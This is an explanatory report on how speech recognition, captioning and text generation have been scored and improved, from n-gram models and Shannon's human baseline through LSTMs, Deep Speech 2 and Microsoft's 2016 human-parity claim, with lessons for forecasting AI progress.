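# Progress in speech recognition, image captioning and text generation, and what it implies for forecasting AI

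## The tasks and how they are scored

Speech recognition, image captioning and text generation all produce written language. A speech recogniser turns a recording into a transcript, a captioning system writes a sentence that describes a photograph, and a text generator continues a passage from the words already there. Around 2010 machine transcripts were full of mistakes and machine prose was barely coherent. By 2026 the output often matched human work on the standard tests. Researchers have long scored these systems, in speech since the 1970s, when the US defence research agency ARPA began to fund competing systems. The scores can therefore help show how fast artificial intelligence improves, and whether its past pace is any guide to its future one.

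### One word after another

All three tasks can use the same mechanism. A sequence model, meaning a model that reads or produces an ordered series of items, writes its output one token at a time. A token is the unit of text the model handles: a word, part of a word or a character. Before each token the model computes a probability for every token it could write next. The chain rule of probability turns these into the probability of a whole sentence:

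$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}P(w_k\mid w_1,\dots,w_{k-1})$$

The rule is exact, so the only difficulty is estimating the factors. A model that estimates them is called a language model. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2026), gives an example from speech recognition. "I will be back soonish" and "I will be bassoon dish" sound much alike, but a recogniser can choose the first because "back soonish" is the more probable sequence.

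Older recognisers kept a separate language model for that purpose. In the newer design that Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition*, describe, one network does both jobs, and the recording $X$ simply joins the conditions:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid X)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},X)$$

The formula describes a captioning system if $X$ is a photograph, and a text generator if $X$ is removed. To produce words, a program can take the most probable token at each step, extend several candidate sentences in parallel and pick the best at the end, or draw tokens at random according to their probabilities.

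### Loss and perplexity

A good language model gives high probability to text that people really wrote. Suppose a model meets the sentence "She closed the door" and had given its four words these probabilities:

| Word | Probability, given the words before it | Minus the natural log |
|---|---|---|
| She | 1/8 | 2.08 |
| closed | 1/64 | 4.16 |
| the | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| door | 1/4 | 1.39 |

The probability of the sentence is the product, 1/4096. This product shrinks as texts get longer, so researchers use the loss instead, which is the mean of the last column, 8.32 / 4 = 2.08. Lower is better. Half of the total loss comes from "closed", the hardest word to predict. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 8. This means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words. With logarithms to base 2, the same loss is 3 bits per word, which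 gives the same perplexity, 2³ = 8.

Training lowers perplexity on the training text, which is one reason researchers report it so often. Two models' perplexities are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary. If the training data includes test sentences, a problem called contamination, the score looks better than it should. Jurafsky and Martin warn that lower perplexity usually goes with a better transcript or translation but does not guarantee one.

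### Prediction by counting

Neural networks had to beat the n-gram model, which IBM and Carnegie Mellon University brought into speech recognition in the 1970s. An n-gram is a sequence of n words. The model assumes that only the last few words matter and estimates the next one by counting n-grams. A bigram model uses one preceding word, and a trigram model uses two.

Jurafsky and Martin use an example from a dialogue system that answered questions about restaurants in Berkeley. In 9,332 sentences from its users, the word "i" occurs 2,533 times and is followed by "want" 827 times, so the bigram probability of "want" after "i" is 827/2533, or 0.33. The probability of "i want english food" is the product of 0.25 for opening with "i", 0.33 for "want" after "i", 0.0011 for "english" after "want", 0.5 for "food" after "english", and 0.68 for ending the sentence there, which comes to 0.000031. With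 "chinese" in place of "english", the same counts give about 0.00019, six times as much. The difference reflects what people in Berkeley liked to eat, not grammar.

Using more of the preceding words improves a model's predictions, up to a point. Jurafsky and Martin trained three models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. Perplexity was 962 with no preceding word, 170 with one and 109 with two. But the number of possible sequences grows rapidly with their length. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words, with a vocabulary of 29,066. That vocabulary allows some 844 million two-word sequences and about 7 × 10¹⁷ four-word sequences, nearly all of which Shakespeare never wrote. After "It cannot be", a four-gram model of Shakespeare has only six possible continuations, and one of the sentences it generated contains a line taken verbatim from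 *King John*.

A sequence that never occurred in training gets a probability of zero, and a single zero makes the perplexity of a whole test text undefined. Engineers worked around this by moving a little probability from seen sequences to unseen ones, or by mixing trigram, bigram and single-word estimates. These fixes don't let the model use distant context. In "The keys that she left on the table last night were gone", the choice between "was" and "were" depends on "keys", nine words earlier, but a trigram model uses only "last night". The infini-gram project of 2024 can count sequences of any length in 5 trillion tokens of text, but a counting model can use a long context only if exactly those words have occurred before, so its counts for "keys" don't help it with "passports".

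### A human baseline for prediction

People can predict text too, so the score they get on the same test under stated conditions can serve as a human baseline. Claude Shannon measured an early one in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He had a person guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, counting the space as a 27th letter, and gave the correct letter after each wrong guess. The person guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly (69%) and made most of the errors at the beginnings of words and syllables.

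In a second version the person kept guessing until the letter was right, and Shannon noted the number of guesses. Those numbers carry as much information as the text itself: an identical twin of the guesser, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could rebuild the passage from them. This let Shannon put bounds on the entropy of English, the average number of bits per letter that even a perfect predictor would still need. If $q_i$ is the share of letters found on the $i$-th guess, then

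$$\sum_i i\,(q_i-q_{i+1})\log_2 i\;\le\;\text{entropy}\;\le\;-\sum_i q_i\log_2 q_i$$

When the guesser could see the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was right in 80 of 100 cases. The lower and upper bounds on entropy were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, compared with an estimate of 3.1 bits from the statistics of three-letter sequences alone.

Shannon acknowledged that the estimate is rough. More context cannot make English less predictable, but his samples were so small that the upper bound rose from 2.2 to 2.8 bits when the guesser knew six letters instead of five. He proved the lower bound only for an ideal guesser. The main experiment used passages from a single biography of Thomas Jefferson, and guessers generally did somewhat worse on newspapers, scientific prose and poetry.

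Comparing people with machines is even less exact. Shannon put the average English word at 4.5 letters. Counting a space after each word, his bounds for people convert to a perplexity of roughly 10 to 140 per word. The *Wall Street Journal* trigram model's perplexity of 109 is within that range. This doesn't show that trigrams predict English as well as people do, because the human range is very wide and the model was trained on 38 million words from the same newspaper it was tested on.

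### Word error rate

Speech recognition has a simpler score, because there is normally one right answer. A scoring program lines up the machine's transcript with a human one, the reference, and counts the words that the machine substituted, deleted or inserted:

$$\text{WER}=100\times\frac{\text{substitutions}+\text{deletions}+\text{insertions}}{\text{words in the reference}}$$

In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the reference transcript of a garbled telephone utterance has 13 words. The system's output contains six substitutions, one deletion and three insertions, so the word error rate is 10/13, or 76.9%. Insertions can push the rate above 100%. Most laboratories tidy both transcripts before counting errors, for instance by dropping "uh" and "um" and treating "I'm" and "I am" as the same, so the rate depends partly on the tidying rules.

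WER's main weakness is that it gives every word equal weight. In an example from the blog post *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017), someone says "let's meet up Tuesday". One recogniser writes "let's meet up today" and another writes "let's meet Tuesday". Each has made one error in four words, a WER of 25%, but only the first has changed the day of the meeting. Even at a WER of 5%, every 20-word sentence could contain a mistake. *Canoe schemata nama gary anaconda*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, looked at an automatic transcript with two wrong words in 41, a WER of only 4.9%, in which the name of one of the speaker's thesis advisers had become "NAT direct". According to Jurafsky and Martin, researchers broadly agree that "Tuesday" should count for more than "of", but have not found a weighting that suits every use.

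### BLEU and CIDEr

Captions and translations have no single right answer, so researchers usually score them with a reference-based metric, which compares the machine's sentence with several that people wrote. *Bleu* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) introduced the best-known one for translation. BLEU computes the fraction of n-grams in the machine's sentence that also occur in a human reference, separately for lengths of one to four words. It then takes the geometric mean of the four fractions and lowers the score if the output is too short. A repeated word counts only as many times as it occurs in a reference, so "the the the" scores poorly.

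On a single sentence, BLEU can score a wrong caption far above a correct one. Suppose the reference is "a dog runs along the beach" and the machine caption is "a dog runs on the beach". Five of the caption's six words match, as do three of its five two-word sequences, one of its four three-word sequences and none of its three four-word sequences. BLEU here is the fourth root of the product of these fractions, so it is zero. The caption "a dog runs along the road" gets the place wrong, but its fractions are 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3, which multiply to 1/3 and give a BLEU of 0.76. BLEU was designed to pool the counts over a whole test set, where such errors partly cancel, and it agrees with human judgment much better there than on single sentences.

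Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) built CIDEr, a metric specifically for captions, and collected up to 50 human captions per image. CIDEr also compares n-grams of one to four words, after reducing each word to its stem, but gives more weight to those that are rarer across the collection, so "beach" counts for far more than "a". In a set of 1,000 images, a word that occurs in the descriptions of all of them has a weight of log(1000/1000), which is zero, while one that occurs for only ten images has a weight of log(1000/10), about 4.6. The score is the average cosine similarity between the machine caption's weighted n-grams and those of each human caption. A caption scores well if it resembles what most people wrote, though Vedantam and colleagues point out that this is often not the caption people like best.

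Vedantam and colleagues tested the metric by showing workers two captions and a human reference and asking which caption was closer to the reference. CIDEr gave the higher score to the caption they chose 84% of the time, but that average includes many easy pairs in which one caption described a different picture. When both captions were machine-written and described the same image, CIDEr agreed with the workers 72.2% of the time, compared with 63.6% for BLEU and 50% for chance. Any claim that machines match people depends on comparing human captions with machine ones. On those pairs CIDEr agreed with the workers 92.1% of the time, less often than BLEU and the other two metrics in the trial. Vedantam and colleagues also expected developers to tune systems to the score, and added a variant, CIDEr-D, that penalises repetition and mismatched length.

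### Test set, metric and human baseline

Every score in this history depends first on the choice of test set. Jurafsky and Martin list rough error rates for leading speech recognisers around 2023 and 2024: 1.4% on clearly read audiobooks, 5.8% on telephone calls between strangers, 11% on calls between family members, 16.2% on interviews with African American speakers and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. The audiobook figure is low partly because the collection's compilers ran an existing recogniser over it and put the speakers it transcribed most accurately into the "clean" half.

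The choice of metric and its settings also matter. The older metric METEOR agreed with people more often than CIDEr did when each photograph had five human captions, but less often when each had 48. A simple version of BLEU got worse as Vedantam and colleagues added reference captions.

Researchers say a system has reached "human parity" when it equals or beats the measured human score. Ian Beaver, writing in the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, stresses that this holds only for the collection tested. Laboratories disagreed about the human score on telephone speech, and human scores also vary with the material. Vedantam and colleagues had people do the same task as CIDEr, predicting which caption was closer to the consensus. CIDEr scored 82% on both photographs and clip-art scenes, while people scored 90% on the photographs and 83% on the clip art.

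## Text generation with recurrent networks, 2010 to 2017

A recurrent network avoids both weaknesses of the n-gram model, its short window and its separate counts for similar words. It processes a text one token at a time and carries forward a list of numbers, the hidden state, that summarises the text so far. Between 2010 and 2017, recurrent networks became better than n-gram models at predicting text. By 2017 they could generate single sentences that could plausibly appear in a newspaper, but not a coherent page.

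### The recurrent update

At each step the network combines the current token with the hidden state from the step before. Sutskever, Martens and Hinton (2011), in *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the standard version as

$$h_t=\tanh(W_{hx}x_t+W_{hh}h_{t-1}+b_h),\qquad o_t=W_{oh}h_t+b_o$$

Here $x_t$ represents the current token as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that token's position. The $W$s are matrices of weights, the $b$s are constants, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The output $o_t$ holds one score for every possible next token. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The same weights apply at every step, so the equations set no limit on how far back the context can reach. Words used in similar ways can end up with similar weights, so examples with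 "keys" can improve predictions for "passports".

To train the network, a program unrolls it through time, making one copy of the network per token, with each copy passing its hidden state to the next. This gives an ordinary deep network whose layers all share the same weights. The program runs a stretch of text through the copies and computes the loss. It then works backwards from the last copy to the first, using the chain rule to compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Because the copies share their weights, the program adds up their contributions to the gradient before it adjusts each weight to lower the loss. Unrolling over a whole corpus would take too much memory, so Sutskever and colleagues cut their text into sequences of 250 characters.

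### Vanishing gradients

Take the sentence about the keys that "were gone". To learn that "keys" calls for "were", the program has to carry the gradient back from the verb to the noun. In a network with a single hidden unit and recurrent weight $w$, each step back multiplies the gradient by

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}=w\,(1-h_t^2)$$

If each step multiplies the gradient by 0.9, about 35% of it is left after 10 steps. After 100 steps, only $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.000027, is left, and the network can hardly learn how the end of a passage depends on its beginning. If the factor is 1.1, the gradient grows by $1.1^{100}$, or nearly 13,800 times, and the weights change erratically. Larger networks multiply by matrices instead of single numbers, but their gradients shrink or grow in the same way.

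"Keys" and "were" are nine steps apart for a network that reads words but about 40 for one that reads characters. Multiplying by 0.9 at each step leaves only 1.5% after 40 steps. According to Sutskever and colleagues, researchers nearly abandoned recurrent networks because of proofs of this exponential decay in 1991 and 1994 and poor results in practice.

### The LSTM

In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a remedy, long short-term memory or LSTM. It adds a second list of numbers, the cell $c_t$, and gates that control what goes into it and out of it. Graves (2013), in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, uses this version:

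$$\begin{aligned}
i_t&=\sigma(W_i[x_t,h_{t-1},c_{t-1}]+b_i)\\
f_t&=\sigma(W_f[x_t,h_{t-1},c_{t-1}]+b_f)\\
g_t&=\tanh(W_g[x_t,h_{t-1}]+b_g)\\
c_t&=f_t\,c_{t-1}+i_t\,g_t\\
o_t&=\sigma(W_o[x_t,h_{t-1},c_t]+b_o)\\
h_t&=o_t\tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}$$

Square brackets mean that lists of numbers are joined into one longer list. The function σ gives values between 0 and 1, so each gate controls what fraction gets through, separately for every number in the cell.

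- The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new content $g_t$ enters the cell.
- The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old content stays. Despite its name, a value of 1 keeps everything.
- The cell $c_t$ is the sum of the old content that stays and the new content that enters.
- The output gate $o_t$ (no longer the list of scores) sets how much of the cell shows in the hidden state $h_t$, from which the network computes its prediction.

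For instance, one number in the cell could record that the subject is plural. The input gate would open at "keys", the forget gate would stay near 1 through "that she left on the table last night", and the output gate would open in time for the verb.

The fourth equation helps with vanishing gradients. The plain network passes its whole state through a weight matrix and a tanh at every step, whereas the LSTM only scales the old cell value by $f_t$ before adding new content. Along this path, each step back therefore multiplies the gradient by $f_t$ alone. With a forget gate of 0.999, 90% of the gradient survives 100 steps. A gate of 0.9 would lose it as fast as before, so the design works only where training pushes the gate close to 1. Gradients can still explode, so Graves capped them.

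### Recurrent networks against n-grams

The first clear improvement over n-gram models came from a simple recurrent network without LSTM gates. In *Recurrent neural network based language model*, Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues (2010) trained networks of this kind and a five-gram model on the same 6.4 million words of newspaper text. The five-gram model had a perplexity of 221, and a single network with 400 hidden units had 171. A mixture of the five-gram model and three networks that kept updating their weights on the test text reached 121.

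The mixture lowered perplexity by 45% but a speech recogniser's word error rate by only 18%, from 13.5% to 11.1%. The networks' advantage over n-grams grew with the amount of training data. Combining a network with the five-gram model cut perplexity by 19% after 200,000 words of training and by 29% after 6.4 million, although Mikolov and colleagues also used a larger network with the larger training set. Their most complex models took several weeks to train. The team carried the gradient back only one step, and conceded that simple recurrent networks did not seem able to capture truly long context.

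### Text one character at a time

Sutskever and colleagues had their network predict characters instead of words. This shrank the vocabulary to 86 symbols and allowed the network to spell words it had never seen, but it also made every dependency span more steps. They kept the gradient usable with a training method that accounts for the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. They also made the recurrent weights depend on the current character, so that an "i" after a verb stem such as "fix" could strongly predict "ng".

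The network had 4.9 million parameters and was trained on about 100 megabytes of text for five days, using eight graphics processors. On Wikipedia it scored 1.60 bits per character, slightly better than a strong model based on exact context matches (1.66) but worse than the compression program PAQ (1.51). The range Shannon found for people was lower still, though he used a smaller alphabet.

The samples had a large vocabulary, few non-words apart from invented names, and mostly sound grammar. The network closed brackets 30 characters after opening them, which a character n-gram model could do only by counting 31-character sequences. Given "England, Spain, France, Germany," it usually continued with more places, including Massachusetts. But the samples made little sense. One began "The meaning of life is the tradition of the ancient human reproduction" and soon moved on to street forests and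 a dynamic fairy called Dan. Sutskever and colleagues had picked this sample as the most intriguing of fewer than ten. They thought that brute force might improve the text much further if networks had millions of units and billions of connections. Models with billions of parameters did write far better text within a decade, though they used a different architecture.

Graves used LSTMs to predict both words and characters. He tested word-level prediction on the Penn Treebank, a set of *Wall Street Journal* articles with 930,000 words for training and a vocabulary of 10,000. A network with 1,000 LSTM units and about 54 million weights had a perplexity of 138, hardly better than the 141 Mikolov had recorded for a five-gram model. The training text was small enough for the network to memorise. Adding random noise to the weights during training made that harder and reduced perplexity to 126. Graves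 then let the weights adapt during the test, a technique called dynamic evaluation, and reached 117. This is a valid test because the network predicts each word before learning from it, but it gives the network an advantage over models with fixed weights. Mikolov had already reached 89.4 by combining many models.

Graves trained a character-level network with seven layers and 21.3 million weights on 96 million bytes of raw Wikipedia, including its formatting codes. It scored 1.67 bits per character, or 1.33 with dynamic evaluation. Its four-page sample has headings, lists, links and nested tags in roughly the right order over hundreds or thousands of characters. The sample also includes invented names such as "Lochroom River". Missiles appear throughout because the training text ended with an article on intercontinental ballistic missiles.

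Graves himself said the sample makes no sense beyond short phrases. He said a larger network or more data might help, but thought it futile to expect meaningful language from a machine with no experience of the physical world. Models trained only on text were writing coherent articles by 2020, which counts against his doubt, at least as a forecast of how the text would read.

### Karpathy's essay

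*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2015) brought character models to a wide audience. Andrej Karpathy, then at Stanford, released code for training an LSTM on a text file, and showed imitations of Shakespeare, Wikipedia, Paul Graham's essays, a geometry textbook and the Linux source code. The Linux experiment used 474 megabytes of code and networks with about 10 million parameters. Karpathy found that the generated code looked right, with brackets and indentation mostly in order, but used undefined variables.

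*Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Li, 2015) found individual cells that tracked the length of a line or whether a quotation was still open. These cells are better evidence that the networks had a working memory than the Shakespearean tone of their output, which n-gram models can copy too. *Revisiting Karpathy's 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'* (Thomas, 2025) reports that repeating Karpathy's experiments produced text that was laid out like a play but made no sense.

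In a forum post titled *[Link]: The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, one reader took the samples as a sign that strong AI might be near, and another replied doubting it. The essay offered little evidence either way, because it showed what the networks could produce but did not measure how fast they were improving.

### Sampling temperature

How a sample reads also depends on a setting that has nothing to do with training. Before drawing the next token, a program can divide all the scores by a number $T$, the temperature:

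$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the network's score for token $i$. Suppose that after "The dog chased the" only three words are possible:

| Temperature | cat | ball | moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as the network computed them. At 0.5 the word "moon" almost disappears, and at 2 it comes up in nearly one draw out of five. Karpathy warns in the notes to a browser demo that low settings keep producing the same common words. High settings produce more variety and more mistakes. The same network can therefore produce repetitive or error-filled text depending on the temperature, which is one more reason not to judge progress from published samples.

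### The One Billion Word Benchmark

The Penn Treebank is so small that the main difficulty is stopping a network from memorising it. In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues at Google (2016) used the One Billion Word Benchmark instead, with about 0.8 billion words and a vocabulary of 793,471. A five-gram model had a perplexity of 67.6. The best earlier single model, a recurrent network combined with n-gram features, scored 51.3 with 20 billion parameters. The Google team reached 30.0 with a two-layer LSTM of 1.04 billion parameters, and 23.7 by averaging ten LSTMs with another model.

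Larger networks scored much better. One-layer LSTMs with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 units scored 54.1, 48.2 and 43.7. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to prevent memorising, also made a large difference and improved one large LSTM's score from 37.9 to 32.2. A plain recurrent network scored about 5 points worse than an LSTM of similar size.

With 32 graphics processors, a small LSTM beat the old record after two hours. The best model needed five days to reach a perplexity of 35, ten days to reach 32.5 and three weeks to reach its final score. The advance looks bigger in perplexity than in loss. Perplexity fell 42%, from 51.3 to 30.0, while loss fell only 14%, from 3.94 to 3.40.

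Jozefowicz and colleagues published sentences from their model without picking them by hand, though they left out short and politically incorrect ones. "Check back for updates on this breaking news story" could come from any news site. Another sentence puts Hever Castle, which is in Kent, on Long Beach, and a third says that coffee and cacao products can do no harm to the body. The sentences were largely grammatical and in newspaper style, but their facts were unreliable. The benchmark could not test whether a model keeps to a topic or a plot, because its compilers had shuffled the sentences in it.

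### How much came from tuning

New designs kept setting records on the Penn Treebank. In 2014, Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues published a perplexity of 78.4 for an LSTM with 24 million parameters. At about the same size, the recurrent highway network, which processes each token several times, later reached 65.4, and NAS, a design found by automated search, reached 64.0. Better designs seemed to be driving the progress.

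Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) checked this in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* by using the same automatic tuner on all three designs. The tuner searched for each design's best learning rate, dropout rates and other settings. The search for a single four-layer LSTM took about 1,500 training runs.

| Design, 24–25 million parameters | Published perplexity | After equal tuning |
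|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, scored best. With 10 million parameters it scored 59.6, better than the highway network with 24 million. Melis and colleagues retrained their best models from different random starting points and concluded that a gap of 1.0 is large enough to trust. By that standard the LSTM clearly beats the highway network. Its lead over NAS is narrower, and with one layer each the two score about the same, at 59.5 and 59.7.

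Part of the LSTM's 20-point gain came from changes other than tuning in the narrow sense. Melis and colleagues used methods that Zaremba's team had not, such as a newer form of dropout and a single table of word vectors for both input and output. Without the newer dropout their LSTM scored 64.5, and without the shared table 63.2. Results on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles about twice the size of the Penn Treebank, show the effect of tuning more cleanly. A one-layer LSTM scored 76.3 on WikiText-2 with settings tuned for the Penn Treebank, and 65.9 with settings tuned for WikiText-2. The design, size and training text were the same, so the settings alone improved the score by 10 points, nearly as much as the gap between Zaremba's LSTM and the highway network.

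The published comparisons were lopsided because researchers adjust a new design many times during development, then often compare it with an old score for the old design. This would explain why the highway network gained only 3 points from the tuner. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their own set-up favoured LSTMs. On raw Wikipedia text, their LSTM scored 1.30 bits per character and missed the highway network's record of 1.27, most likely because they trained it for about a tenth as long. Papers also left out some of the know-how. Graves admits in a footnote that he had capped gradients for all his earlier LSTM papers and forgotten to mention it.

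For forecasting, this means that part of a published trend can come from tuning. Perplexity on the Penn Treebank did fall, but someone reading a chart of the records would have credited new designs with gains that an LSTM could match with better training. Such gains are also partly catch-up. Once everyone tunes well, there is less left to gain from tuning, so extrapolating from the catch-up years will overestimate later progress.

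Other gains came from changing the test procedure. Adding a cache that raises the probability of recently seen words lowered the perplexity of a carefully trained LSTM from 2017 from 57.3 to 52.8. *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017) improved on that by updating the weights during the test, as Graves had done.

A model's design still affects its results when the comparison is fair. *Mogrifier LSTM* (2019) tuned a modified LSTM and the plain one with the same automatic search, and the modified version scored 3 to 4 points better on the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2. Later comparisons also found a measurable gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers.

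## Speech recognition and the first claims of human parity, 2009 to 2017

Recurrent language models made speech recognisers more accurate, but the larger change in these years was in how recognisers matched sounds to words. Error rates on recorded telephone calls fell from about 15% in the mid-2000s to about 5% in 2017. In October 2016 a team at Microsoft announced that its recogniser had reached human parity on such calls. Five months later a team at IBM remeasured the human error rate, got a lower figure and rejected the claim.

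### The hidden Markov recogniser

Until about 2010, most recognisers used Bayes' rule to choose the word sequence $W$ that best accounts for a recording $X$:

$$\hat W=\arg\max_W\;P(X\mid W)\,P(W)$$

An n-gram language model supplied $P(W)$, the probability of the words, and an acoustic model supplied the other factor, the probability that those words would produce that sound.

The program first cuts the recording into overlapping slices, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting every 10 milliseconds. It describes each slice with a few dozen numbers, such as the energy in different frequency bands. A pronunciation dictionary turns each word into phones (single speech sounds), and each phone has three states, for its beginning, middle and end. "Cat" has three phones, so if someone takes 0.3 seconds to say it, nine states have to cover 30 slices.

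A hidden Markov model describes how they do so. At each slice the speaker either stays in the current state or moves on to the next, with a fixed probability for each. The states are hidden because the program has only the sound and must infer them. For one particular sequence of states $s$, the probability is

$$P(X,s\mid W)=\prod_t P(s_t\mid s_{t-1})\,p(x_t\mid s_t)$$

and adding this up over all possible state sequences gives $P(X\mid W)$. The last term gives the probability of a sound in a given state. Older recognisers modelled it with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves, so that one curve could cover low voices and another high ones.

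The hardest standard test was Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls from the 1990s in which strangers discuss a set topic. Language Log's *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016) quotes the summary of a 1995 conference paper that reported cutting the error rate from around 70% to around 50%. By the mid-2000s the rate had settled at about 15%, according to *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017). A forecast that it would stay there into the next decade would have been badly wrong.

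### Deep networks as acoustic models

In a comment on the Language Log post, the cognitive scientist Athanassios Protopapas recalled a 1996 job interview at BBN, a leading speech laboratory. When he said he wanted to work on neural networks for speech recognition, he was "almost laughed out of the room". In 2009, deep networks began to beat Gaussian mixtures, first at recognising phones (individual speech sounds) in read sentences and then on telephone calls.

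The new recognisers were hybrids. They kept the hidden Markov model and the n-grams, and a deep network replaced the Gaussian mixtures. The network takes a slice together with its neighbours and computes $P(s\mid x_t)$, the probability of each state given the sound. The hidden Markov model needs the reverse, so the program divides by how common each state is:

$$p(x_t\mid s)\;\propto\;\frac{P(s\mid x_t)}{P(s)}$$

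Without the division, a common state such as silence would count twice, once in the network's output and again in the hidden Markov model.

*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton et al., 2012) collected results from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. With 309 hours of training calls, a recogniser with Gaussian mixtures had an error rate of 23.6% on Switchboard, and one with a deep network had 16.1%. A Gaussian-mixture recogniser trained on about 2,000 hours, more than six times as much data, did worse than the deep network, at 17.1%, even though it made several passes over the audio and adapted to each speaker, which the other two did not.

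Recurrent networks improved on this again. In *Speech Recognition with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves, Mohamed and Hinton (2013) stacked LSTMs that read the recording in both directions and tested them on TIMIT, a small collection of read sentences with every phone (speech sound) labelled. A network with one layer had a phone error rate of 23.9%, and one with five layers of the same width had 18.4%. Their best network, which also predicted each phone from the ones before it, reached 17.7%. These results can't be compared with the Switchboard figures, which measure errors in words.

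### Connectionist temporal classification

A hybrid recogniser still needs a pronunciation dictionary, and usually an older recogniser to assign a state to every slice of the training audio. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Alex Graves and colleagues introduced in 2006, trains a network directly on recordings and their written transcripts. This is difficult because a transcript doesn't show when each letter occurs in the recording, and the recording has many more slices than the transcript has letters.

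For each slice, the network gives a probability to every letter and to one extra symbol, the blank, shown here as a dash. A path is a choice of one symbol per slice. To turn a path into text, the program merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. Suppose a recording of "go" has three slices and the network outputs these probabilities:

| Symbol | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
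| g | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| o | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| – | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Five paths turn into "go". The path "ggo" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.108. The others are "goo" (0.180), "go–" (0.090), "g–o" (0.072) and "–go" (0.054). The probability of the word is their sum, 0.504. In general,

$$P(y\mid X)=\sum_{\pi\to y}\;\prod_t P(\pi_t\mid X)$$

where the sum covers every path $\pi$ that turns into the text $y$. Training raises this sum for the correct transcript, so nobody has to decide which path is the right one. A real recording has far too many paths to list. The program works through the slices in order and pools all the paths that have reached the same point in the text.

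The blank makes double letters possible. The path "goo" gives "go", because the two o's merge. To write "goo", the network needs a blank between the two o's, as in "go–o", so it needs at least four slices.

CTC multiplies the slice probabilities together, which treats each symbol as independent of the others given the recording. The network's choice of letter doesn't depend on the letters it has already produced, so engineers often add a separate language model. Attention-based recognisers, which appeared around 2015, don't rely on this assumption.

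### Deep Speech 2

The best-known CTC recogniser of the period came from the Chinese company Baidu. In *Deep Speech 2*, Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015) trained the same kind of network for English, on 11,940 hours of speech, and for Mandarin, on 9,400 hours. Faster training code cut experiments from weeks to days, which let the team try many more designs.

They also compared the English system with people. Two crowd workers transcribed each clip, and the team kept the better of the two transcripts. The word error rates included these:

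| Recordings | Deep Speech 2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper text read aloud | 3.60% | 5.03% |
| Audiobooks, clear speakers | 5.33% | 5.83% |
| Audiobooks, harder speakers | 13.25% | 12.69% |
| Indian accents | 22.44% | 22.15% |
| Continental European accents | 17.55% | 12.76% |
| Real background noise | 21.79% | 11.84% |

Amodei and colleagues claimed only that the system was competitive with human workers "in several cases", and the table supports this. The system made fewer errors than the workers on clear read speech but almost twice as many on noisy speech. The near-tie on Indian accents reflects the workers' limits as much as the system's ability, since most of them were in the United States and also found those accents hard.

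### Microsoft's 2016 study

Conversation is harder to recognise than read speech, and hybrid recognisers still had the lowest error rates on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. In September 2016, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues reported an error rate of 6.2% in *The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition System*. Researchers had for years cited a human error rate of 4%, but the Microsoft team traced that figure to a "personal communication" with no data behind it.

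Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, therefore measured human accuracy themselves. Microsoft already sent dozens of hours of audio a week to a commercial transcription firm, where one person transcribed each recording from scratch and a second listened again and corrected the transcript. One week the team added a standard test set from 2000 to this audio without telling the transcribers. The test set consists of Switchboard calls between strangers and CallHome calls between friends and relatives. The transcribers heard the same short segments as the machine, with one speaker at a time, which kept the voices separate but removed the context of the conversation.

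The transcribers' error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, and the machine's was 5.9% and 11.1%. On Switchboard, a test of more than 21,000 words, each made well over a thousand errors, and the machine made about a dozen fewer. A February 2017 revision of *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* reported improved machine error rates of 5.8% and 11.0%. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017) confirmed with the usual tests that even this gap was not statistically significant, so the result is better described as a tie than as a win for the machine.

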